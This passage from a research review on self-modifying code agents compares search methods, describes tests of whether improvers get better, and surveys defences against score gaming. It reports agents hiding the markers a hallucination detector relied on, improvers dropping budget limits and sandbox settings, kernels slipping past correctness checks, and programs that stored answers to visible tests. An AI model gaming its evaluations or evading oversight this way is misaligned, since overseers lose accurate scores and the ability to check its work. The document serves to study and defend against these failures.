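| Comparison | Held equal | Benchmark | Without the change | With the change |
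|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huxley against Darwin | 800 task attempts | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | 53.3% | 56.7% |
| | | Polyglot | 27.1% | 30.5% |
| Mendel against Huxley | 200 task attempts and 24 edits | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| | | Polyglot subset | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| Group-Evolving Agents against a Darwin-style search | 60 new agents | SWE-bench Verified | 56.7% | 71.0% |
| | 40 new agents | Polyglot | 68.3% | 88.3% |
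| SIFT with and without its judge | Limit of 30 edits | Polyglot, 225 tasks | 29.8% | 35.1% |

The Huxley-Gödel Machine solved 34 of 60 SWE-bench tasks, two more than the runner-up. SICA solved 30, although its search broke down after 360 attempts because its prompts had become too long for the model. These gaps are too small to rank the three selection rules. The greedy rule also scored much closer to the archive here than in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

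Comparing the two methods at the same number of task attempts also leaves out the computation used to make edits. In 800 attempts, the Huxley-Gödel Machine can create about 55 agents, while the Darwin Gödel Machine, which uses 60 attempts on each promising variant, can test only about 13. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used less than half as much processor time on SWE-bench and about a seventh as much on Polyglot, but much of this saving comes from running edits and tests in parallel.

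A longer search, with 8,000 attempts, gives better evidence that the Huxley-Gödel Machine finds real improvements. With GPT-5 mini, the score on all of SWE-bench Verified rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used, the score rose from 34.8% to 40.1%. This is about the same as the 39.6% scored by SWE-agent, a human-designed agent, with the same model. Wang and colleagues did not try the other selection rules at this budget.

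The comparison between the Mendel and Huxley systems is the most closely matched, because both made the same number of attempts and edits, and the model used similar amounts of text in each. Mendel leads by only three tasks on SWE-bench but by about nine on Polyglot. Mendel also led when the agents that had evolved on Polyglot were tested on other benchmarks. On a set of SWE-bench Pro tasks, Mendel's agent solved 26.7% and Huxley's solved 13.3%, compared with 16.7% for the starting agent. On SWE-bench Multilingual, they solved 55.0% and 43.3%, compared with 41.7% for the starting agent.

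But Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they had few independent runs, and one of their results suggests that luck affects the scores considerably. Without hybridization, the Mendel system scored 74.6% on Polyglot, slightly below the Huxley system, even though it could still compare attempts at different tasks. Either the new kinds of edit work well only together, or scores vary by several points from one run to the next.

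Group-Evolving Agents shows the largest lead on SWE-bench, but its comparison is harder to interpret. Both methods began with Claude Haiku 4.5 and switched to the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 partway through. The switch came at the same stage for both, so it favours neither, but the total rise from 20.0% to 71.0% is not due to self-modification alone. The score of 56.7% also cannot come from a single test on all 500 tasks, because it would mean solving 283.5 of them. It must be an average or come from a smaller test, and if the test was smaller, the score is not directly comparable with 71.0%. Even with equal numbers of agents, the two methods may use different amounts of compute, since each agent in a group has more evidence to read.

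SIFT has the best support from repeated runs. Three more searches with the judge scored between 32.0% and 35.6%, all above both the single search without the judge and the 30.7% that the Darwin Gödel Machine reached after 80 edits from the same starting agent. Fu and colleagues report the cost of the main search as $87 in one place and $150 in another. Both are far below $22,000, but Polyglot is a much cheaper benchmark than SWE-bench. Even without the judge, SIFT almost matched the Darwin Gödel Machine with far fewer edits, so part of the saving must come from something other than the judge, such as the newer model that wrote the edits.

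A stronger judge model improved the score more. The 35.1% result used GPT-5.4 as the judge, a much stronger model than the o3-mini that solved the tasks. With GPT-5 mini as the judge, the score was 31.6%, only 1.8 points higher than with no judge. A builder with access to a stronger model could also use it to write the edits, but the Polyglot experiments do not compare these two ways of spending money on it.

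## Measuring whether the agent gets better at improving itself

An agent can earn a high task score without having become better at improving itself, because a search can find better and better agents while the procedure that edits them stays the same. Researchers call this procedure the improver; the meta agent in *Hyperagents* is one example.

### Comparing improvers from the same start

Comparing the gains from earlier and later edits in a run can mislead, as Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) explain in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*. Suppose that agents A and B both score zero, and that any improver would add 10 points to A and 80 points to B, perhaps because B does good work but writes its answers in the wrong format. If an early improver works on A and a later one on B, the later one will appear to be 70 points better, even though the two improvers are equally good. Gains can also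 shrink as an agent approaches the highest possible score, even while its improver is getting better.

The agent and its improver change together during a run, so the run covers only two of the four combinations that matter:

| | Old improver | New improver |
|---|---|---|
| Old agent | Measured in the run | Needs a separate test |
| New agent | Needs a separate test | Measured in the run |

Let g(s, I) be the average gain when improver I works on agent s with a given budget. The new improver is better for agent s if

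g(s, new) > g(s, old)

Both sides of this inequality refer to the same agent, which an ordinary run never provides. Chen and colleagues prove that if each state of the agent always comes with the same improver, no number of further runs can settle the question. It takes a different experiment, which they call a swap test:

1. Make two copies of one starting agent.
2. Give one copy to the old improver and the other to the new one, with the same budget, and keep both improvers fixed.
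3. Score the resulting agents on held-out tasks.
4. Repeat the test, because both the edits and the scores depend partly on chance.

If one program both solves tasks and edits itself, its old and new versions can each edit a copy of the same third program.

For example, MetaRSI's developers made two copies of one released system and had the original improver work on one and an updated improver on the other. With equal budgets, the original improver added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2, so updating the improver added 2.3 points from that starting position.

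Many researchers instead compare a full run with one in which the improver may not change. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's version of this comparison, the first agent made every edit in the second run. This tests whether letting the improver change improves the results of a whole run. It does not isolate the improver's effect, because the improvers in the two runs are soon working on different agents. The branch score that Wang and colleagues use has a similar weakness. It measures how well an agent's descendants perform, but each agent edits its own code, so a branch can do well because it had a better starting point.

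Chen and colleagues also checked how often researchers run a swap test. They searched for papers up to October 2026 with "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in the title or abstract, and found 90 that report experiments and apply the term to their own system. In 26 of these, the researchers claim to have produced a better improver. Twenty-three include some related comparison, and 22 of those comparisons favour the proposed method. Only four use identical starting points and equal budgets.

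Even among these four, the evidence varies in quality. One, MASS, uses a single model as agent, evaluator and improver. Its scores from model judges rose, but its results on two benchmarks with executable tests stayed flat. Another, STOP, had mixed results that depended on the foundation model.

### STOP, the Self-Taught Optimizer

The first clean formulation of the problem with a language model came from Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*. They treat the improver as a function that takes a program and returns a better one:

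s′ = I(u, s, L)

Here s is the program to improve, u is the function that scores it, L is the language model and I is the improver. The quality of an improver is the average score of the programs it returns over a set D of tasks, each with its own u and s. Zelikman and colleagues call this the meta-utility:

û(I) = average of u(I(u, s, L)) over the tasks in D

An improver is itself a program with a score, so it can work on its own code. The loop replaces s with the improver's code and u with the meta-utility:

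I(t) = I(t−1)(û, I(t−1), L)

The first improver, I(0), was very simple. It asked the model for several improved versions of a program, scored them and returned the best.

The main experiment used a puzzle called learning parity with noise. The program receives strings of ten bits, each with a label that depends on a hidden subset of the bits. If the subset is the first and fourth bits, for example, the label is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Some of the labels are wrong, and the program has to predict the labels of new strings. While rewriting the improver, the model received only a template with placeholders for the task, so it could not tailor the improver to this puzzle.

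With GPT-4, the first improver had a meta-utility of 61%. Over five runs, average meta-utility on new instances of the puzzle rose during the first three rounds of self-improvement, although individual runs sometimes got worse. The rewritten improvers were more elaborate search procedures. One, from a ten-round run, kept the three best programs found so far instead of only the best, and adjusted how often it asked the model for more random suggestions based on how well those had worked.

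Weaker models made the improver worse. GPT-3.5 started higher than GPT-4, at 65%, mainly because GPT-4 tended to write complicated programs that ran out of time. But GPT-3.5's average then fell, and only three of its 25 runs gained at least 3%. Some of its improvers replaced random pieces of text in a program, which did little damage to a short puzzle solution but could ruin the improver's longer code. Others accidentally returned programs unchanged, and the search selected them because most edits made programs worse, so progress stopped. The open model Mixtral declined more slowly because it mostly made small, harmless changes, such as better documentation.

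Zelikman and colleagues then applied one of the better improvers to five new tasks without further changes. GPT-4 had produced this improver after four rounds on the parity puzzle.

| Task | Starting program | After the first improver | After the rewritten improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| String puzzle from a programming contest | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
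| Satisfying a logical formula (3-SAT) | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Dividing a network to cut the most links (maxcut) | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| Parity without noise | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

This is a swap test, since both improvers started with the same program for each task and used the same model. The rewritten improver did better on all five tasks, though only slightly on the assignment problem. The researchers kept the budgets equal by enforcing them from outside the improvers. When enforcement had been less strict, improvers that ignored the limits scored better and were selected.

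The table covers only one improver, which the researchers chose because it had done well, and only small algorithmic problems that a computer can score quickly. Its scores measure how well the improver works on other programs, and Zelikman and colleagues point out that an improver that is better at such tasks need not be better at rewriting itself. Far stronger models have since replaced the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and the two weaker models. STOP remains useful mainly for its definitions and test design.

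### Hyperagents

*Hyperagents* applied the idea to larger programs and harder tasks. Each run of its main experiment combined two domains other than coding. In paper review, the agent predicted whether a machine-learning conference had accepted a paper. In robot reward design, it wrote a reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. The reward had to make the robot walk forward during the search and raise its torso as high as possible in the final test.

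Zhang and colleagues ran each method five times for 100 iterations and tested the best agent from each run. The table gives medians, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Method | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any edits | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| *Hyperagents* without an archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
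| *Hyperagents* with a frozen meta agent | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, customised by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| *Hyperagents*, full system | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |

For comparison, an existing review agent designed by people scored 0.630, and a standard reward function that rewards height directly scored 0.348.

Only part of the rise from 0.0 to 0.710 in paper review reflects better judgment of papers. The first agent scored zero because it did not write its answers in the required format, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that part of the early improvement came from learning to do so. An agent that guessed at random in the correct format would score about 0.5, so 0.5 is a better baseline than zero for measuring improvement in judging papers.

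The scoring rules may also have widened the gaps between methods. An agent that failed the short first test in either domain scored zero on the remaining tasks in both, so a method that never solved the format problem in paper review would have had trouble making progress with robots as well.

In both domains, the full system's lead over the version with a frozen meta agent was statistically significant, but its lead over the hand-customised Darwin Gödel Machine was not. With only five runs per method, the test can detect only a difference that appears in nearly every pair of runs, so the full system may still be somewhat better. Zhang and colleagues observed that robots trained with the full system's rewards almost always learned to jump, while those trained with the hand-customised machine's rewards often learned only to stand tall.

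To measure the meta agent directly, they defined improvement-at-k, or imp@k. A fixed meta agent produces up to k new task agents, starting from a given task agent and continuing from its descendants. Validation scores determine which of these is the best, and then

imp@k = test score of the best new task agent − test score of the starting task agent

The researchers used k = 50 and tested agents on grading solutions to olympiad-level mathematics problems, a domain not used in the earlier runs. The score was the share of grades that matched those of human experts. From each of the five earlier runs, they took the agent whose descendants had improved on it the most, giving less credit for gains that took many generations. They then made all four combinations of old and new parts.

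| Meta agent | Starting task agent | imp@50 |
|---|---|---|
| First | First | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) |
| First | From the earlier runs | 0.100 (0.0–0.560) |
| From the earlier runs | First | 0.620 (0.550–0.660) |
| From the earlier runs | From the earlier runs | 0.630 (0.540–0.630) |

The first and third rows form a swap test, because two meta agents start from the same task agent and make the same number of attempts. Nearly all of the benefit comes from the evolved meta agent. Chen and colleagues excluded *Hyperagents* from their count of true swap tests because its transfer experiment moved the task agent and meta agent together. The November 2026 version of *Hyperagents* reports the two separately, which answers that objection.

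Agents from the hand-customised Darwin Gödel Machine showed no such ability. Their median imp@50 was 0.0 when Zhang and colleagues moved them to mathematics grading. Their gains in the earlier domains had depended on instructions that people wrote for those domains.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to general tools that the meta agents had built for themselves, including a tracker that compared the average of the last five scores with that of the previous five, and a file of notes. According to the notes from one run, version 55 was the most accurate reviewer, at 63%, but too harsh, since it accepted only 25% of papers, while version 64 was better balanced at 61%. Accuracy later dropped to 52% after a change led the agent to accept 94% of papers, and the next edit tightened the criteria for rejection. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from inspecting the code and notes,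 and the four-way comparison tests the meta agents only as a whole.

The first task agent scored zero in mathematics grading because of the same formatting problem as before, so an imp@50 of 0.620 partly reflects the meta agent fixing the output format. The first meta agent usually failed to do this in 50 attempts, so the evolved ones were clearly more capable. But the test does not show how much better they would be at improving an agent that already worked. The first and evolved meta agents may also have used different amounts of computation.

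Another experiment started from ProofAutoGrader, a working agent that people had designed for this benchmark. After 200 iterations with an evolved meta agent, accuracy rose from 0.670 to 0.700 on the test set and from 0.561 to 0.601 on the full benchmark. These smaller gains are probably a better guide to what the system can add to a competent agent. Repeating the experiment with the initial meta agent would show how much of the improvement is due to the earlier self-improvement.

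Zhang and colleagues also tested whether improvements accumulate from one run to the next, using runs of 200 iterations in which the meta agents could keep changing. Runs that started with the evolved agents reached 0.640, and runs that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not significant. They note that gains become harder to achieve at higher scores. Still, the evolved agents had already reached 0.630 in 50 iterations with their meta agents frozen. Another 150 iterations and the freedom to edit the meta agent added only 0.010, while the agents that started from scratch nearly caught up. The earlier runs gave the evolved agents a head start, but there is no sign in these results that the gains grow.

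### AIDE²

In AIDE², one research agent rewrites the code of another. The company Weco AI published its first report on the system on July 14, 2026, and called the result the first experimental evidence that recursive self-improvement works, according to a blog post from the next day (Noqta, *AIDE²*, 2026). Five Weco AI researchers gave a full account in September in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

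The system has two loops. In the inner loop, an agent tries to improve a piece of code for each task in a set. The tasks include training machine-learning models, solving combinatorial problems from programming contests and improving the scaffolds of other agents. The agent sees a public score while it works, then returns one solution, which the system scores on private data. The agent's grade is the average of its private scores. Each task has a fixed dollar budget that covers model calls and running the solutions, so an agent cannot earn a higher grade by spending more.

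In the outer loop, a second agent reads earlier versions' code and grades, then rewrites the best version. If the new version gets a higher grade, it becomes the one to rewrite next. The outer agent was Weco's production agent, which the company had developed over two years. It used Claude Opus 4.7, while the inner agents used the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash.

The run lasted eight days without human intervention and produced 99 rewrites, of which the system accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the production agent's 0.749. The final version sometimes explored other strategies instead of always building on its best solution. It also gave the model a short summary instead of the full history of its attempts, which made typical prompts 7 to 50 times shorter, depending on the benchmark. Shorter prompts can allow more attempts within a fixed budget.

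Seven accepted rewrites may sound like proof of steady progress, but luck alone would produce several. If no rewrite is any better than the original, the first one still has a 1/2 chance of getting the highest score so far, the second a 1/3 chance and so on. For 99 rewrites, Chen and colleagues calculate that the expected number of accepted changes is

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

The figure for AIDE² would be slightly lower because some rewrites crashed and received no grade. Two other complete runs accepted two and four rewrites.

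Tests on other benchmarks provide better evidence. Srikanth and colleagues tried the final version on four benchmarks that had not influenced the search, and it matched or exceeded the production agent on all of them. One benchmark, improving a physics-based weather model, was unlike any task in the search. On it, the final version and an earlier one, version 47, found nearly the same good solution in all three attempts, while the starting agent and the production agent found a comparable one at most once. The evolved agents also reward-hacked less on a separate set of tasks.

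But a fixed production agent made every rewrite in the main run, so these gains show that it could improve another agent's code, not that the improver itself got better. Srikanth and colleagues tested for that separately in what they call an ignition test. Version 47 and the production agent each served as the outer agent in three runs of 50 steps, with version 47 always the starting inner agent.

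| Outer agent | Average final grade | Steps to reach the final range |
|---|---|---|
| Version 47 | 0.780 | about 20 |
| Production agent | 0.782 | about 40 |

Version 47 may have worked faster, but its final grade was no higher, and the runs varied widely. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive and say a decisive test would cost too much.

Weco claims a correspondingly modest level of self-improvement. The blogger 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026), in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* ("How does AI teach itself?"), describes the company's scale:

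- Level 0: the system can run the loop, but people improve the agent faster.
- Level 1: self-improvement is more cost-effective than human research and development.
- Level 2: the improved agent is also a better improver.
- Level 3: progress keeps speeding up on the same budget.

Weco claims only Level 1. It tested for Level 2 and did not claim it.

The company has an interest in good results because it develops the agent, and it also chose the search tasks and the tests. In its favour, it reported an inconclusive ignition test and graded the agents on data they could not see. The claim to Level 1 is harder to assess. Comparing eight days of computing with two years of engineering understates the work behind the run, because the outer agent was the product of those two years and the starting agent was a simplified version of an earlier Weco agent. Another company could not get the same result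 in eight days without an outer agent of similar quality. The benchmark results support a narrower claim, that a strong research agent can improve a simple one until the two perform equally well.

### The survey's verdict

In their September 2026 survey, Wu, Wen and colleagues use separate criteria for better task performance, lasting gains and better ways of producing updates. They found that ways of producing updates had improved only in limited settings, with no reliable acceleration. The main constraints they name are feedback quality, interactions between updates and the need for independent validation. The November 2026 survey *What Improves, Who Drives It* also stresses that producing stronger agents does not necessarily mean developing a better way to improve them.

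The later results from *Hyperagents* strengthen the evidence that agents can get better at improving themselves. In a domain they had not seen, the evolved meta agents were better improvers than the first one when given the same starting point. But acceleration still has not been shown. That would require a series of swap tests in which each new improver beats its predecessor by a wider margin than the last one did, with the total cost included. STOP comes closest to this, because Zelikman and colleagues tested the improver from every round on the same tasks with the same starting program. However, its average rose for only about three rounds, which is too few to establish that the gains were growing.

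## Preventing the agent from gaming its fitness score

A fitness score is only an approximate measure of what the builder wants, and a search that tries many variants and keeps the best-scoring ones tends to turn up its flaws. Suppose that one edit in a hundred happens to exploit a mistake in the evaluator and earns a perfect score without doing the work. The chance that at least one of 80 edits does so is

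1 − 0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 55%

and with 300 edits it is about 95%. That variant then outranks all the honest ones, and any descendants are likely to inherit the exploit. Nobody has to intend this, and it can happen even when the edits are random.

People who evolved programs ran into this problem long before language models could write code. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects dozens of cases. In one, a program-repair system called GenProg was given a faulty sorting program to fix. The tests checked only whether the output was in order, so GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list. In another, the evaluator compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One variant deleted the files, and the evaluator then gave every variant a perfect score.

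In a third case, the researcher Charles Ofria wanted to keep simulated organisms that copied themselves from copying faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it copied faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stay inactive in the test environment and kept copying faster outside it.

### Luck, poor proxies and altered measurements

A variant can get a high score for the wrong reason in three ways, and each calls for a different remedy.

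A variant may get a high score by luck. In SIFT's search on Terminal-Bench, for example, the agent with the best search score turned out to be slightly worse than the starting agent. Srikanth and colleagues warn that in AIDE², where the best-graded version becomes the next one to rewrite, a single false gain can derail the rest of the search. Retesting high-scoring variants on new tasks corrects such errors.

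The score may also be a poor proxy, rewarding something other than the aim. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, such as building a database or an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the written specification required. On one task, building a C compiler, the search produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It then produced a program that only looked up stored answers to the visible tests, and selected it over the real compiler because it passed 97% of the visible tests, though it passed none of the hidden ones. Running the visible tests again would not have helped, because the stored answers would have passed every time.

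Such blatant cheating was rare in these experiments. More often, the agents wrote separate pieces of code that each passed their own test but did not work together. One database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. The agent was not trying to cheat, but a search that relied on the visible score would still have overrated the database.

Finally, a variant can change the measurement itself, as the program that deleted the answer files did. More tests of the same kind don't help either, since the variant controls their results.

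### The hallucination experiment

The best-documented case in a self-modifying code agent comes from a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine. When the record of an agent's work grew very long, its model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote out a tool call and an invented result as ordinary text without calling the tool. In one example it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary from the company that helped develop the system, explains that this text becomes part of the record, so the agent later proceeds as if its code had passed the tests.

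Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 150 iterations to see whether it could solve this problem. The agent's code added special markers to the record whenever it really used a tool. A model that imitates earlier tool calls tends to copy the markers too, so a marker in the model's own text reveals an invented call. Each agent attempted three programming tasks and could earn up to two points on each:

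- up to one point for having no invented tool calls in the log
- up to one more, available only if the log was clean, for using tools every time the agent called the model.

The final score was the average for the three tasks, so it ranged from 0 to 2.

One variant scored 1.67, possibly from two points on two of the tasks and one on the third. Its ancestors had first improved the records of tool use and then tried several remedies, such as deleting a tool call from the model's text when no tool had run. Zhang and colleagues consider this a partial but honest solution. Deleting the text keeps false results out of the record, but the model may go on inventing them.

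Another variant reached a perfect 2.0 after only two edits, but it had not solved the problem. It had changed how it recorded tool use so that the markers the detector looked for no longer appeared, despite instructions not to change those markers. The detector therefore found no problems.

The agents could not see the checking functions while they edited themselves. Zhang and colleagues found that gaming was more frequent when the functions were visible, but they do not report how much more. Hiding the functions was not enough in this case because the markers came from code the agent could edit. The edit boundary has to protect both the evaluator and the evidence it uses.

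### Lost budgets and impossible accuracy in STOP

In STOP, the improver was supposed to limit how often it called the model and the scoring function. Zelikman and colleagues first wrote these limits into the improver's own prompt, but the model often left them out when it rewrote the improver, for the sake of "simplification". At least one version also tried to create a new connection to the model with higher limits. The researchers then moved the limits into the description of the scoring function, which the improver was not rewriting.

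They also found a mistake in their own scoring formula, which divided the number of correct predictions by the number of test items. They had assumed the predictions would be in a simple list, but one program returned them in a different arrangement, and its calculated accuracy was more than 1,000%. Such an arrangement can make the computer compare every prediction with every label. With 100 of each and half of all pairs matching, there would be 5,000 matches and a calculated accuracy of 5,000%. That figure is obviously wrong, but a similar mistake that raised the measured accuracy from 60% to 70% could easily have gone unnoticed.

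Zelikman and colleagues generated 10,000 modified improvers, and fewer than 1% removed the setting that kept code in a sandbox, with or without an explicit warning against this.

### False speed-ups

Some of the most striking cases involve kernels, small programs that run calculations on graphics processors. Researchers often use AI systems to speed up kernels because speed looks easy to measure. In February 2025, Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, which evolves kernels written in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. Like a self-rewriting agent, it selects candidates by score, though it improves kernels rather than its own code. The company reported that the kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as standard code.

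Some of the speed-ups that Sakana AI claimed for its "AI CUDA Engineer" were false. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user noticed that the system had found a memory flaw in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. A news report, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), quotes the company's admission that this had happened. A follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), describes kernels that passed the checks of KernelBench, a widely used test set, with false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times, and introduces a stricter benchmark in response.

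Other groups have reported similar gaming. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists kernels that did no work and others that the submitted program never called. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) reports code that hid some of its running time from the timer. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), agents that could see the whole codebase wrote kernels that returned saved answers from an earlier run, and people had to add rules against this.

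AIDE² provides a more encouraging result. Srikanth and colleagues had several of its agents speed up kernels timed in isolation, then put those kernels into programs that train neural networks. They counted a speed-up as reward hacking if it did not carry over to these programs.

| Agent | Rate of reward hacking in 38 cases |
|---|---|
| Starting agent | 55% |
| Version 47 | 39% |
| Final version | 32% |
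| Production agent, built by people | 39% |

The search had not used kernel tasks or measured reward hacking, so the decline was a side effect. It may have come from grading each agent on data it could not see, which favours solutions that work more generally. The final version also includes a reminder in every coding prompt that hidden data will determine the score. But Srikanth and colleagues could not identify which edits caused the change. There were only 38 cases, and the final version's advantage over the production agent amounts to about three of them. Nearly a third of the final version's speed-ups were still false.

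The final version had also repaired a faulty evaluator. In one task, if a solution failed one test case, the scoring program crashed on all of them, and the agent added a patch to prevent this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the agent fixed the fault instead of exploiting it. The repair was useful, but it means that the agent's code could affect how the system scored its work, and a harmful edit might have used the same access.

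### How often it happens

The choice of foundation model affects the gap between visible and hidden test scores. When Zhao and colleagues compared models on the *SpecBench* tasks, all of them did almost equally well on the visible tests, but the weaker ones did much worse on the hidden tests. Even the strongest models passed a larger share of the visible tests than the hidden ones.

The largest gap between visible and hidden scores was also wider for larger programs. It was 21 points on tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and 100 points on those with more than 25,000 lines. The agents in these tasks wrote other programs rather than editing themselves, so the gaps may differ for self-modifying agents.

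Longer searches tend to lead to more gaming. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, an earlier version of the *SpecBench* work, followed three models as they tried to improve kernels and contest programs over 100 steps. On KernelBench, the share of tasks that appeared to have improved exceeded the share that really had by 26.4 percentage points after ten steps and by 57.8 points after 100. The easy, real improvements seem to come early, and later changes increasingly raise only the score.

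Overall, 73.8% of the kernel results and 46.8% of the contest results improved on the visible measure but not on the real one. Not all of this was cheating. A kernel may be faster in isolation but not noticeably speed up a program that spends most of its time on something else. The contest results could also reflect ordinary overfitting, because the agents saw only a few of the test cases.

### How well the defences work

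The most basic defence is to keep the evaluator where the agent cannot change it, as the trusted runtime does for the Lean agents. This would have protected the markers in the hallucination experiment. But it can't correct a score that rewards the wrong thing, and an agent can learn a lot from the scores alone. Anthropic removed all the correct answers from the workspace of its AI research agents and had them send their predictions to a remote scoring service. The agents still gamed the score, and unlimited submissions made this worse. A cap on submissions helped only when it was very strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours of work. Such a cap would be hard to apply to a self-modifying agent, since a search through 80 variants needs at least 80 scores.

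Hidden tasks work well against memorised answers, as the fake C compiler shows. They become less useful once the system uses their scores to choose which versions of the agent to keep, as AIDE² did with its private grades.

Replacing tasks during the search, as the Lean system does, should also make stored answers useless.

 

Adding new tasks does not prevent gaming if the flaw is in the shared evaluation code. All KernelBench tasks at the same level use the same program to check and time kernels, so a trick that makes the timer report too short a time also works on a new task.

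Using several measures helps if they have different flaws. If one edit in a hundred games each of three unrelated checks, only about one in a million games all three, whereas one in a hundred would still get through if the checks shared the same flaw. The AIDE² kernel test combined two quite different measures, speed in isolation and speed in real use.

Showing the agent more of the tests has mixed effects. When Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap between visible and hidden scores on the database task fell from 35 points to 9. On the C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points, as the agent struggled to satisfy more tests with conflicting requirements.

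Audits of the top scorers have caught much of the known gaming. People discovered the missing markers by reading the Darwin Gödel Machine's recorded edits, and an outside reader exposed Sakana's false speed-ups. Auditing the highest scores and largest jumps first makes sense because successful exploits end up there. Physical limits can also help. *SOL-ExecBench* compares kernels with the fastest speed the hardware allows, and any result beyond that limit must be wrong. Audits are less reliable for small, plausible-looking gains.

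Asking the agent to audit itself has worked less well. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, the model sometimes reviewed its own search for signs of gaming. A review after each new best score reduced the rate of reward hacking from 78.5% to 59.1% on KernelBench, but raised it from 44.1% to 64.8% on the contest problems. Even the benefit on KernelBench may be fragile, since reviews after a random 15% of steps helped but reviews after 10% or 20% did not.

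Formal checkers give the strongest protection where they apply, because a convincing but invalid proof earns nothing. But the builder must still specify everything they want. Zhao and colleagues tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision and that passed a standard suite of more than 900 programs. It handled most valid programs correctly but accepted many invalid ones that a compiler should reject, because the suite never tested for this. Even a proof that the compiler translates every valid program correctly would not show that it rejects invalid ones.

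### Whether patching is enough

Developers could treat gaming as an ordinary software bug and patch each exploit when someone finds it. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) provide the best test of this approach in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*. They first asked three strong models to pass 1,968 command-line tasks without solving them. The models saw only the task descriptions, not the checking code, and found a way to cheat on 323 tasks (16%).

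The researchers then automated the patching. One model attacks the evaluator, a second patches the flaws this exposes, and an honest solver checks that real solutions still pass. The cycle repeats until the attacker fails or the budget runs out. The attacker can read the checking code to find more flaws, and patches from one task can spread to others.

| Measure | Before patching | After patching |
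|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, attacks based on known exploits | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench, a stronger model's own attacks | 76% | 0% |
| Terminal-Bench, attacks based on known exploits | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal-Bench, a stronger model's own attacks | 39% | 17% |
| Terminal-Bench, honest attempts accepted | 76% | 65% |

On KernelBench, patches written by a fairly weak model, Gemini 3 Flash, stopped attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. However, the final evaluator also rejected every honest kernel in the test. The automated check had missed this problem because its only reference solution did not need a standard function that the patches had blocked. After the researchers had the patching model relax two of the defences, the evaluator accepted 98% of Gemini's honest attempts and 92% of Claude's, and the attacks still failed.

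Terminal-Bench was harder to secure because its tasks vary much more, so a patch for one often doesn't protect another. More than a third of the attacks based on known exploits still succeeded, and the stricter checks rejected honest solutions more often. In a self-modifying system, such checks could discard good variants and favour those that solve tasks in the expected way.

Patching is therefore worthwhile, especially when many tasks share one evaluator, but it stops only the exploits that the attacker finds. In a self-modifying system, the builder also needs to rescore the archive after a patch, because variants that used the exploit may have false scores and their descendants may have inherited it.

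Some tasks can't be protected from gaming by improving their tests alone. One Terminal-Bench task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the contents. From inside the container, the result looks like an ordinary deletion, so a test run there can't catch an agent that skips the overwriting. The builder has to redesign the test environment or leave such a task out of the score.

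## Checking that goals and safeguards survive repeated edits

A variant can earn its score legitimately and still lose something its builder cares about, such as an instruction to refuse harmful requests or a step that asks the user before deleting files. Long before anyone built self-modifying code agents, theorists asked the related question of whether an intelligent agent that can edit itself would keep its goals.

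### The argument for goal preservation

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 lecture, the computer scientist Omohundro (2009) argued that an agent able to modify itself would usually preserve its goals, because it judges a possible change by the goals it has now. An agent that loves books would have a strong reason not to give itself the goal of burning them, since its future self would then work against what it currently wants.

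He allowed three exceptions. A utility function might refer to itself, for example by rewarding the agent for the time during which its stored utility function is zero. An agent short of memory might delete parts of its utility function that it never expects to use. An agent under threat might give itself a desire for costly revenge and reveal that desire to deter attackers.

The argument assumes that the agent foresees what an edit will do and judges the result by its present goals. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, examined what happens when either assumption fails. In their model, the agent takes an action in the world at each step and also chooses its policy (its rule for picking actions) or its utility function for the next step. Each step earns between 0 and 1, and later steps count for less:

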